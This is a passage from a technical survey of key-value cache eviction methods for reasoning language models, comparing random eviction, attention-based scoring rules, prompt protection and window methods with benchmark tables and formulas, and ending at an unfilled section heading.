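The complete method, EpiKV, also takes into account which tokens the model is currently attending to. Every 128 tokens, it recalculates the queries of the last eight tokens in one layer, computes the attention they would give each cached token, and ranks the cached tokens by their average attention. The table divides the errors on 495 MATH-500 problems, with a budget of 1,024 tokens, into outputs that reached the 8,192-token limit and outputs that ended with a wrong answer. RaaS is the timestamp rule of Hu and colleagues.

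| Method | R1-Llama, hit limit | R1-Llama, wrong | R1-Qwen, hit limit | R1-Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| Fixed score | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |
| EpiKV with current queries | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |

On R1-Llama and R1-Qwen, the fixed score produced 33 and 38 more endless outputs than the full cache, but hardly any more wrong answers. Reading the current queries removed nearly all of the extra endless outputs on R1-Llama and about half on R1-Qwen. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.3% on R1-Llama and from 70.7% to 75.2% on R1-Qwen.

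One problem was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. With the fixed score, R1-Llama found the correct answer, 2220, repeated it hundreds of times, and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit. With current queries, it checked the answer and stopped after 3,505 tokens.

The fixed-score version limits how many tokens it keeps from each stretch of the trace, so it often leaves part of its memory budget unused. When Kolawole and Smith filled the free space with the tokens that had the next-highest fixed scores, looping became more common in most of their tests. Their explanation is that a fixed score keeps tokens the model has stopped reading.

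The set-up may exaggerate the effect. The models always chose the most probable next token, which can make long outputs unstable, and R1-Llama ran to the limit on 89 problems even with a full cache. Some of the tests with a filled cache also renumbered the remaining tokens after each eviction, which alone made H2O loop on every problem at the smallest budget. At a budget of 4,096, the fixed score did slightly better on both models than the version with current queries.

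DynTS gives the opposite result, since filling its selection window by a score fixed when each token was written raised accuracy by about two points. Its trained score, its budgets of at least 3,000 tokens, or its random sampling of tokens could explain the disagreement. ForesightKV did well with a budget of only 1,024 tokens by combining training on finished traces with the latest attention, which suggests that a predictor is most useful when it can revise its scores.

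## The view that ranking the reasoning tokens hardly matters

DynTS kept most of its accuracy even when its cache held only the question and the recent text, so ranking the older reasoning tokens may add little, whichever score a system uses. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this with Random Attention, which keeps the whole prompt (the question and any instructions) and evicts other tokens at random.

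### Random eviction against four scoring rules

If the prompt occupies positions 1 to $\ell$, the score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \infty \;\text{ for } i \le \ell, \qquad s_i \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1) \;\text{ for } i > \ell$$

Every 64 generated tokens, each key-value head (a group of attention heads that share keys and values) gives tokens new random scores and keeps those with the highest. The newest 64 tokens are exempt. Because the heads draw independently, each keeps a different sample of the trace. Wang and colleagues treat the method partly as a null hypothesis, on the reasoning that a scoring rule isn't extracting useful information if it can't beat random numbers at the same budget.

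They compared it with SnapKV, R-KV, TriAttention and VaSE. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (Chang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VaSE, which reserves part of the cache for tokens with unusually large value vectors and fills the rest by sampling, favoring tokens with more recent attention.

The tests used three Qwen3 models, with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning. Budgets were about a quarter of a typical trace, or a third for code, and outputs could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The researchers ran each problem from AIME and HMMT, both mathematics competitions, 16 times, each GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench problem four times, and each MATH-500 problem twice. They called a difference significant only if it passed both a sign test and a bootstrap test that resampled whole problems. The table gives the percentage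 of correct answers for Qwen3-4B, with the budget in brackets.

| Method | MATH-500 (1,024) | GPQA Diamond (2,048) | AIME 2025–26 (4,096) | HMMT (4,096) | LiveCodeBench (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.9 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 46.2 | 80.7 |
| Random Attention | 87.4 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 74.4 |
| TriAttention | 86.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 75.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 70.0 |
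| R-KV | 81.0 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 37.1 | 71.2 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 50.7 |

Across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning, Random Attention was significantly ahead in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly behind in one, against TriAttention on code with Qwen3-32B (80.6% to 83.4%). It had three more losses on Qwen3-14B, to TriAttention by 2.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.1 on MATH-500, and to VaSE by 2.6 on AIME. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so chance could account for a few of the significant results in either direction.

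Random Attention's 31 wins overstate the case against scoring, because SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE can evict the question. TriAttention is a fairer comparison because, like Random Attention, it keeps the whole prompt. Across the 20 comparisons between them, the difference ranged from 2.8 points in TriAttention's favour to 2.9 points in Random Attention's, and averaged 0.0.

A better score might still beat random eviction, even though the best available one only tied with it. With random eviction, Qwen3-4B was still 6.5 points below the full cache on MATH-500 and 6.3 points below it on LiveCodeBench, which leaves room for a better rule. Wang and colleagues also left out methods that need training, such as ForesightKV, which had the best evidence that a score can help.

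Skipping the scoring saves time when a server is busy. With outputs of 32,000 tokens, random eviction produced 32% to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention in vLLM, a widely used system for running language models. Scoring took only about 2% of the time for a single request, but this version of vLLM compressed caches between steps, so all the other requests waited while it compressed one request's cache. With outputs of 8,000 tokens, both methods were slower than keeping the full cache.

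### Protecting the question

Wang and colleagues barred every method from evicting prompt tokens, to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of losing the question. They also tested a plain window of recent tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500 with a budget of 1,024.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, prompt unprotected | Qwen3-4B, prompt protected | Phi-4, prompt unprotected | Phi-4, prompt protected |
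|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random eviction | 45.9 | 87.4 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Recent window | 24.6 | 84.3 | 66.5 | 88.4 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 89.5 |

Protecting the prompt nearly doubled accuracy on Qwen3-4B with random eviction and more than tripled it with the recent window. Phi-4-reasoning lost less accuracy without protection, probably because its MATH-500 traces were about half as long and went through fewer rounds of eviction.

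The scoring rules that had been losing more of the question gained more from protection. In logs of real runs, SnapKV had kept 11% to 22% of the prompt's tokens in an average head, while R-KV had kept 26% to 67%. Protection raised SnapKV's score by 12.6 points on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B and by 35.2 points on LiveCodeBench with Phi-4-reasoning, from 31.4% to 66.6%. R-KV never gained more than 1.9 points.

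So in many of the earlier comparisons, a new rule may have beaten SnapKV because it ranks reasoning tokens better, or just because it happens to keep the question. Wang and colleagues think the same confusion between better ranking and keeping the question explains why earlier studies found random eviction so poor.

Low past attention is a bad reason to drop a prompt token. As Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, the definition of a tool may receive little attention for thousands of tokens and still be essential when the model uses the tool. A system always knows which tokens belong to the prompt, so it can protect them without predicting which ones will matter.

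### Why a ranking can do worse than chance

Even with the prompt protected, SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE scored 4 to 6 points below random eviction on Qwen3-4B, and also below the recent window. If their token rankings had been uninformative, they should have roughly tied with random eviction, so the rankings seem to have done some harm.

A likely reason is that always keeping the highest-scoring tokens can fill the cache with tokens that carry much the same information, while any token that stays below the cut-off has no chance of surviving. Chang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B and a budget of 512 tokens. When they changed SnapKV to sample tokens in proportion to their attention instead of always keeping the top ones, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 70.9%. However, their set-up didn't protect the question from eviction, so sampling may have helped partly by keeping more of it.

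The same study also gives a reason not to treat all tokens alike. A small share of tokens have value vectors with a very wide range of entries. When Chang and colleagues evicted those tokens first, accuracy fell to 14.3%, compared with about 53% under random eviction, and the model often checked its own work in an endless loop. Reserving 256 places for these tokens raised SnapKV's accuracy from 64.3% to 80.5%, even without sampling. Random eviction also loses some of them, but rarely all at once, which may be why it avoids the collapse.

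### Why repeated draws favour recent tokens

Random eviction isn't neutral about age. A token that survives one draw has to survive another 64 tokens later. With a budget of $B$ tokens, a prompt of $\ell$ tokens and eviction every 64 tokens, its chance of still being in a given head's cache after $n$ rounds is

$$\left(\frac{B-\ell}{B-\ell+64}\right)^n$$

For a budget of 1,024 and a short prompt, this chance is about $0.94^n$, which halves roughly every 11 rounds, or 700 tokens. With a budget of 4,096, it halves about every 2,900 tokens. The result is a soft window that keeps nearly all of the latest text and an increasingly sparse sample of older text.

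Much of the method's success may therefore come from keeping recent tokens. In the four settings where Wang and colleagues tested both, Random Attention scored only 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than a hard window with the prompt protected, so the thin sample of older tokens seems to help only a little.

### Redundancy in the text and across heads

Random eviction can work only if the model can usually do without any particular copy of the information it needs. Wang and colleagues propose two reasons why it can. First, reasoning models restate the results they are still using, so a result rarely appears in only one place. Second, every key-value head stores its own entry for each token, so a token is lost completely only if every head drops it.

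They tested the second kind of redundancy by inserting a statement into real MATH-500 traces that gave an invented variable a four-digit value, then asking for the value 1,536 tokens later, after 15 rounds of eviction. They controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads per layer kept the statement. The model recovered the value in 3% of trials with only the best single head, 1% with only the next best, and 60% with both. It recovered the value in 83% of trials with three heads and 99% with all eight.

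The heads evidently combine partial information, even without an intact sentence. When the researchers distributed the statement's tokens so that no head held two consecutive ones, the model recovered the value in 33% of trials, compared with 39% when they kept the same amount of material as whole sentences.

When each head picks its random tokens independently, the heads together hold many more tokens than any one of them does. Of the tokens generated 1,000 to 2,000 tokens earlier, a single head held only 19%, but the heads together held 78%. When Wang and colleagues made all the heads keep the same random tokens, the combined share dropped to 16%.

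Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, though. At a budget of 1,024, it was 87.1% with a shared draw and 87.4% with independent draws. At 512, it was 78.8% and 78.9%. Copies in different heads are therefore a useful backup for facts that the text doesn't repeat, but they don't seem necessary for ordinary mathematical traces. That leaves repetition in the text as the main explanation. Wang and colleagues inferred this from these results and from earlier work on repetitive traces, but didn't measure how often their models restated the needed information.

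### Facts stated only once

Random eviction should fail when a fact appears only once in a trace and is needed much later. To test this, the researchers stated a passcode 57 rounds of eviction before asking for it. By then, a given head has only about a 3% chance of still holding any one of the passcode's tokens.

| Method | Passcode recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| R-KV | 83.6 |
| VaSE | 34.4 |
| TriAttention | 1.6 |
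| SnapKV | 0.4 |
| Random Attention | 0.0 |

R-KV probably did so well because it penalises tokens with similar keys, which favours an unusual item such as a passcode. Its score clearly contains information about which tokens are irreplaceable. But that information helped R-KV little on the benchmarks, where TriAttention usually did better despite almost never recovering the passcode.

The more common such facts are, the more this exception limits the view. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often a model uses a value that it last stated more than a budget's length earlier. The benchmark results suggest that this is rare in competition mathematics. It may be more common when an agent reads a file once and consults its contents much later, and Wang and colleagues advise against random eviction for that kind of work.

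Code may be an intermediate case. TriAttention won on LiveCodeBench with the two largest models. With Qwen3-32B, random eviction also lengthened the outputs to 18,400 tokens on average, compared with 12,800 for TriAttention. TriAttention may have won because a program can define a name early and use it thousands of tokens later. Code prompts could also explain the result, since they average 557 tokens and can take up half the budget, leaving less room for the trace. Wang and colleagues didn't run the experiments that would separate the two explanations.

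### Keeping only the beginning and the recent text

Window methods drop the middle of the trace. Tang, Zheng and colleagues proposed RollingWindowReasoner in *Not All Thoughts Matter*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. The method keeps a fixed window at the start of the sequence and another at the end. On mathematics, code and science questions, accuracy levelled off once the cache was about half its full size.

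They also tried giving part of the recent window's budget to tokens from the middle, chosen by attention, at regular intervals, or at random. On AIME 2025 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, choosing by attention did no better than keeping the recent text. The size of the first window mattered much more. With 8,192 cached tokens in total, accuracy rose sharply as the first window grew from 4 to 1,024 tokens, enough to hold the full problem statement, and changed little after that.

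Prefix Sliding, by Muennighoff and colleagues, keeps only the prompt and a window of recent tokens. Like Hu and colleagues, they argue that a model rarely needs the steps that led to a result once it has the result. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over 64 runs.

| Recent window | AIME 2025, correct (%) | AIME 2025, average tokens | MATH-500, correct (%) | MATH-500, average tokens |
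|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7 | 47,643 | 89.8 | 9,310 |
| 4,096 | 33.9 | 29,943 | 91.5 | 7,069 |
| 8,192 | 35.8 | 19,373 | 91.4 | 6,229 |
| 16,384 | 35.3 | 19,872 | 91.5 | 6,160 |
| Full cache | 34.2 | 19,158 | 91.7 | 6,056 |

A window of 8,192 tokens matched the full cache on AIME in both accuracy and output length. With 4,096, accuracy was almost the same, but the model wrote 56% more tokens. With 2,048, it wrote about two and a half times as many and solved fewer problems. As with R-KV, the longer outputs suggest that the deleted text was still of some use. Faster generation can make up for the extra length, since at an output length of 32,000 tokens, the model generated 3.7 times as many tokens per second with the 4,096-token window as with the full cache.

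On LiveCodeBench, the model needed a window of at least 16,384 tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it started writing a function, reasoned inside the comments for thousands of tokens, and then continued the code after the opening lines had left the window. This supports the suspicion that code traces depend more on distant text than math traces do.

Such crude rules may work partly because, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out, the remaining cache entries can carry information from the deleted text. Two experiments suggest that they do. Tang and colleagues tested a variant that periodically recomputed the cache from the first and last windows alone, and it did much worse despite having access to the same kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues used a 2,048-token window to recompute the model's predictions for the last 2,048 tokens of a trace. The predictions differed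 substantially from the original ones when they supplied only those tokens, but most of the difference disappeared when they also supplied the previous 2,048. Text that has just left the window still affects what the model writes, but the influence doesn't seem to reach back much further.

### The conflicting result from DynTS

Guo and colleagues report the clearest evidence against random selection. When they randomly chose which older tokens to keep, R1-Llama's average accuracy fell from 61.9% to 42.2%, which was worse than keeping none of them. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that keeping a random sample of older text worked slightly better than keeping only recent text.

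The results for individual benchmarks strengthen the suspicion that the random version had lost the question. The table gives R1-Llama's accuracy in percent. AMC 2023 is a mathematics competition, and GK23EN contains English translations of questions from Chinese university entrance exams.

| What the cache keeps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | GK23EN | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
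| Question and recent text | 44.0 | 27.3 | 85.0 | 44.0 | 71.5 | 85.9 |
| Random older tokens added | 24.6 | 16.0 | 59.5 | 37.4 | 51.7 | 63.9 |
| Lowest-scoring older tokens added | 20.6 | 15.3 | 59.0 | 37.3 | 47.3 | 59.5 |
| DynTS without the question | 19.3 | 14.6 | 59.0 | 38.1 | 47.8 | 59.8 |
| Recent text only | 18.6 | 14.6 | 59.5 | 37.6 | 47.0 | 58.1 |

On every benchmark, the version with the lowest-scoring tokens scores within 1.3 points of the version without the question, and the version with random tokens scores at most 5.3 points above it. Scores this close would be very unlikely if the question had stayed in the cache.

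DynTS protects the question by giving its tokens an infinite score. If Guo and colleagues made the "lowest-scoring" version by reversing the order of all the scores, it would have discarded the question first. If they made the random version by replacing every score with a random number, it would have discarded the question gradually, which would fit its slightly better results. This is a conjecture, because they don't report how they made the random draw, whether they repeated it at each eviction, or whether these versions kept the question. They do say they kept the question in a separate test on finished traces, where random selection also did badly. But that test also removed most of the recent text, and the model had to process the remaining tokens afresh.

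The set-ups also differ in other ways:

- Guo and colleagues used distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, on which Wang and colleagues didn't test random eviction.
- DynTS had budgets of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens and always kept the newest 1,000 to 2,000. Random Attention had budgets of 1,024 to 4,096 and always kept only the newest 64.
- DynTS gives each token one score for the whole model, while Random Attention draws separately for each head.
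- At its larger budget, DynTS evicts nearly 2,000 tokens at a time, so a random draw would leave large gaps in the older text all at once. Random Attention evicts 64 at a time.

None of these differences seems large enough to explain the drop. DynTS's bigger budgets and longer recent windows should have made a poor choice of older tokens less harmful, and sharing one draw across heads barely lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500.

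Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't explain why losing the question lowered R1-Qwen's scores by less than 3 points on average, compared with 22 for R1-Llama. R1-Qwen may restate the question more often or finish more problems before eviction begins, but Guo and colleagues don't test either possibility. Repeating the random version on R1-Llama, while logging which question tokens stay in the cache, would show whether the two studies' results conflict.

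## Whether attention measures contribution

H2O, SnapKV, LazyEviction and DynTS use the attention a token receives to measure its contribution. But an attention weight doesn't show how much the token's value vector adds to the result, or whether the model could have got the same information from other tokens. Even a perfect forecast of future attention would therefore help only to the extent that attention reflects contribution.

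### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention measures contribution before reasoning models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and how much it changes when the word is left out. They found that attention was often uncorrelated with the first measure, and that a completely different set of weights could often produce the same prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the dispute that followed. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results don't rule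 out attention as an explanation in general, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one.

Most of these experiments used simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so the results don't carry over directly to models with hundreds of heads. But a similar mismatch can occur in a Transformer. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined one trained on a number-theory problem, with inputs at numbered positions. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. When the researchers intervened on the model's activations, however, position 31 had the largest effect on the output despite receiving almost no attention, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Attention was a correct guide to the importance of prime-numbered positions as a group, but not to which of them mattered most.

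### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats this mismatch as the defining feature, since a high weight alone could mean that the token is useful. The best-known sink is the first token of a sequence. Softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head must distribute that total even when its query matches none of the earlier keys. The first token can receive this weight because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) credits this explanation to Xiao and colleagues, whose StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens for this reason.

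*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model should act only when a trigger token appears. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves this task almost without error must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every position without a trigger. Attention heads in real models can behave similarly. One in Llama 2-7B spreads its attention widely when the input is code but puts it on the first token when the input is Wikipedia text.

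For this to work, the sink has to add almost nothing to the head's output. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token outputs something close to that token's value vector, so the sink's value vector must be close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves this and observes it in trained models. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 to a number token whose value vector has length 10. The sink adds a vector of length 0.09 and the number token adds one of length 1, so the number token contributes about 11 times as much with a ninth of the attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave the token more than 75% of their attention on average, and concluded that the vector carried no useful content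 there.

Sinks also occur inside the text. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found them at full stops, colons and line breaks, particularly in the middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker ones across 11 model families. A long reasoning trace has hundreds of full stops and line breaks, so a score that sums attention over all heads may keep punctuation instead of results.

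However, a token with little content isn't necessarily safe to delete. If a sink is removed, softmax redistributes its attention to other tokens, whose value vectors are not small. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep information from different tokens from mixing too much. In models that process audio and video, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) suppressed the part of the key vector that attracts attention to sinks. Attention moved to other tokens, but performance fell. A rule based on attention is therefore right to keep the first token, though not for its content. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector, as Kim and Park's PRKV does, measures content better but would rank a sink near the bottom. A rule that uses this score may need to exempt the first tokens from deletion.

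### Three measures of a sentence's importance

Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with causal effects in reasoning traces. They chose ten competition problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged about 4,200 tokens. They stopped analyzing each trace once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

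Their resampling test, which replaces a sentence with one of a different meaning, gives each sentence $S_i$ the score

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

$A$ is the final answer when the model continues from $S_i$, and $A'$ is the final answer when it continues from a substitute $T_i$. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With only two possible answers, a sentence scores 0.02 if it raises the chance of the correct one from 50% to 60%, and 0.51 if it raises it to 90%.

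Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, and its chance of success declined until sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal. This sharply raised the chance, and the model found the correct answer, 19. Calculations tend to score low because the plan has often already determined them.

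To measure attention, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights over the tokens in every pair of sentences, then averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. They identify these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest. Heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half, so the role is fairly stable. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly selected heads. These 16 heads attended most to sentences about planning, doubt and checking, and very little to calculations.

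Receiver heads also seem to matter more than other heads, though this was clear only when over a quarter of the model's heads were disabled. With all 1,920 heads active, the model solved 64.1% of attempts at 32 problems. Disabling 512 receiver heads reduced this to 27.7%, while disabling 512 control heads, matched by layer, reduced it to 37.3%. With 256 heads disabled, the model solved 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the controls, a gap too small to be conclusive.

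The suppression test blocks attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measures how much the predictions for later tokens change. Since the text stays fixed, this resembles evicting a sentence as soon as the model has written it, which makes it the closest of the three measures to future use. The table shows how far the measures agree. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the sentences in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

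| Measures compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Resampling here measures how a sentence affects which later sentences appear, so none of these figures compares attention with the sentence's effect on the final answer.

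The agreement is consistent but weak. Receiver-head attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces. But if the scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.22 means that the more-attended of two random sentences is also the more influential one only about 57% of the time. Even this weak agreement relied on attention from all the later text in the trace, which doesn't exist yet when a sentence has just been written.

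Bogdan and colleagues regard the agreement between suppression and resampling as substantial, given that the two capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. They also point out several weaknesses in the methods:

- A sentence's position affects its attention score. Later sentences compete with more text for attention, which lowers their scores, but their readers are closer on average, which raises them. Exploratory checks found no sign that this invalidated the results.
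- A later sentence may be overdetermined, meaning that several earlier ones would each have been enough to produce it. Replacing any one of them then has little effect.
- Suppression gives the model a kind of input it never met in training, so some of the change in its predictions may be a reaction to the gap itself.

Attention can measure contribution much better when a model learns to use it. Singh and Hakkani-Tür's small network did this and reached a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.22 here. Their traces were short, but the difference suggests that averaging over a few heads discards much of the information.

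It is less settled which types of sentence matter most. Du and colleagues found that relatively few steps changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. In correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt most often had an effect this large. But receiver heads in the larger model gave little attention to calculations. If both findings held for a single model, attention from those heads would miss many of the steps that change the answer.

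*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared causal methods with a single-layer attention test that takes little compute. The paper's own method, AttriCoT, removes each earlier step in turn and measures how much less probable each later step becomes. The single-layer test sets the attention to a step to zero in one layer and estimates the effect on the output with a shallow network. To score each method, the researchers removed the steps it ranked highest and measured the fall in the later steps' probability. On school word problems, across four reasoning models, the single-layer test scored only 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT, even with the best choice of layer. The better version of Bogdan and colleagues' suppression test, which also intervenes on attention, scored 84% to 97% as high. AttriCoT has an advantage because the scoring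 uses the same kind of removal as the method. That advantage can't explain the gap between the two attention tests, and this gap suggests that much of a step's effect is spread over many layers.

### How the answer reads the trace

Answer attention has better support, at least for finished traces. In their retention test, Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the 30% of tokens with the most answer attention were enough for nearly full accuracy. *ThoughtFold* (2026) also uses answer attention to decide which steps to prune, but describes it as a practical proxy that doesn't perfectly explain every dependency.

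Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied the order in which the answer reads the trace. They number the positions in the trace from 0 to 1 and calculate a centroid for each answer token $i$, the average position it attends to:

$$y_i = \sum_j t_j \, \tilde{P}_{ij}$$

Here $t_j$ is the position of reasoning token $j$, and $\tilde{P}_{ij}$ is the share of answer token $i$'s attention to the trace that goes to token $j$. An answer token with attention split equally between positions 0.2 and 0.6 has a centroid of 0.4. In correct solutions to school word problems, the centroid usually moved steadily forward as the model wrote its answer. Attention also returned repeatedly to a few key places, such as constraints, plans and conclusions. In wrong solutions, attention was usually scattered.

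Three annotators judged whether solutions from R1-Llama showed the orderly pattern. They disagreed on three of the 200 solutions in the random sample.

| Sample | Correct, orderly | Correct, not orderly | Wrong, orderly | Wrong, not orderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 |
| 50 correct and 50 wrong | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 |

The association is strong, but its cause is unclear. A model that retells a solution step by step naturally attends to the steps in order, so the pattern may only indicate that the trace contained a clear solution to retell.

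Chen and colleagues also tried to induce orderly reading. They calculated the average difference in activations between correct solutions with high reading scores and wrong ones with low scores, then added it to the model's activations during generation. R1-Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.8% to 88.1%. It rose to 86.7% when they chose the solutions by correctness alone. When they added the difference only while the model wrote its answer, accuracy reached 86.6%, a gain of about ten problems. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from changes to the reasoning, and the evidence that orderly reading itself produces correct answers is weak.

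In one unusual case, the model wavered between 22 and 35 in its trace, settled on the correct 35, and then gave a wrong answer. Its attention was spread broadly over the trace. The model had the right result in its cache but didn't use it, so even perfect retention would not have helped.

### Near and distant influence

A token that matters now may not matter later. Kai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Aware KV Cache Compression for Long Reasoning*, measure this with Forward Influence, which is how much the model's predictions for a later stretch of text change when a token is missing from the cache. For token $x_i$ and a stretch from position $l$ to position $r$, it is

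$$I_{l:r}(x_i) = \frac{1}{r-l+1} \sum_{n=l}^{r} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p(x_n \mid x_{<n}) \,\Big\|\, p(x_n \mid x_{<n} \setminus \{x_i\})\Big)$$

They used it to compare attention with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about a token before reading it:

$$H(x_n) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<n}) \log p(v \mid x_{<n})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. Like surprisal, entropy is available immediately.

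Kai and colleagues ran the test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 scientific papers. They scored the first 2,048 tokens of each paper and selected the top 1%, about 20 tokens, by recent attention, by entropy or by the two combined. The tokens with the most attention mainly affected the text just after the scored section, and their influence faded quickly. High-entropy tokens had much more influence on distant text, up to about 14,000 tokens away. The combined score picked tokens that mattered at both distances.

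This supports the suspicion that rules such as SnapKV are short-sighted, but the experiment used documents rather than reasoning traces, and only the last layer's attention. The text also stayed fixed, so the measure leaves out any influence on what a model would have written. In reasoning, entropy can miss predictable results that later steps need, as surprisal did in Singh and Hakkani-Tür's experiment.

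Kai and colleagues' eviction rule, InfoKV, therefore uses entropy only to supplement attention. It adjusts the entropy for how much the token's hidden state changes between layers, then combines the two scores. A weight of 0.9 on attention worked better than pure attention or a larger share of entropy. On long documents with reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 54.2% with the full cache. With 40% of the cache, it averaged 52.5% using InfoKV and 51.1% using SnapKV. With 20%, the difference between the two methods shrank to 0.4 points. InfoKV also beat RPC, which relies on recent attention, when two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models wrote long outputs in mathematics, code and instruction following.

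### Replacing the first token of a trace

The clearest case of direct reading involves the first word of the reasoning, which has almost no content. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer on average, even when the researchers choose the first word.

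The opening word might affect length only through the sentences that follow it. To rule this out, the researchers took the first 200 tokens of a trace, replaced only the first, and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of further reasoning tokens on GSM8K.

| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Replaced by "To" | Replaced by "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
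| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, so the shorter traces were not simply failed ones. The reverse replacement lengthened the reasoning. The effect was weaker in code, where switching to "To" or "First" shortened the rest of the trace by 5% to 13%.

Liu, Yan and colleagues then compared the model's next-token predictions under the two openings "First" and "Okay", keeping the rest of the text fixed. Most predictions hardly changed. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference, and these positions tended to attend more to the first token. The correlation between sensitivity and attention was 0.32 to 0.40, or 0.25 to 0.38 after the researchers removed position trends.

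Finally, they blocked attention to the first token only at the sensitive positions, which were less than a quarter of the total. This closed 51% to 96% of the difference in length between the two openings. Blocking it at every third position closed less of the gap. Much of the first token's influence therefore depends on direct attention from a small share of positions, which an average over all positions would dilute. The evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't separate the effects of individual sensitive positions. It also concerns length more than correctness. But length matters when a system is short of memory, and a test that only checked whether the answer changed would probably class "Okay" as dispensable.

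### Relayed influence and spare copies

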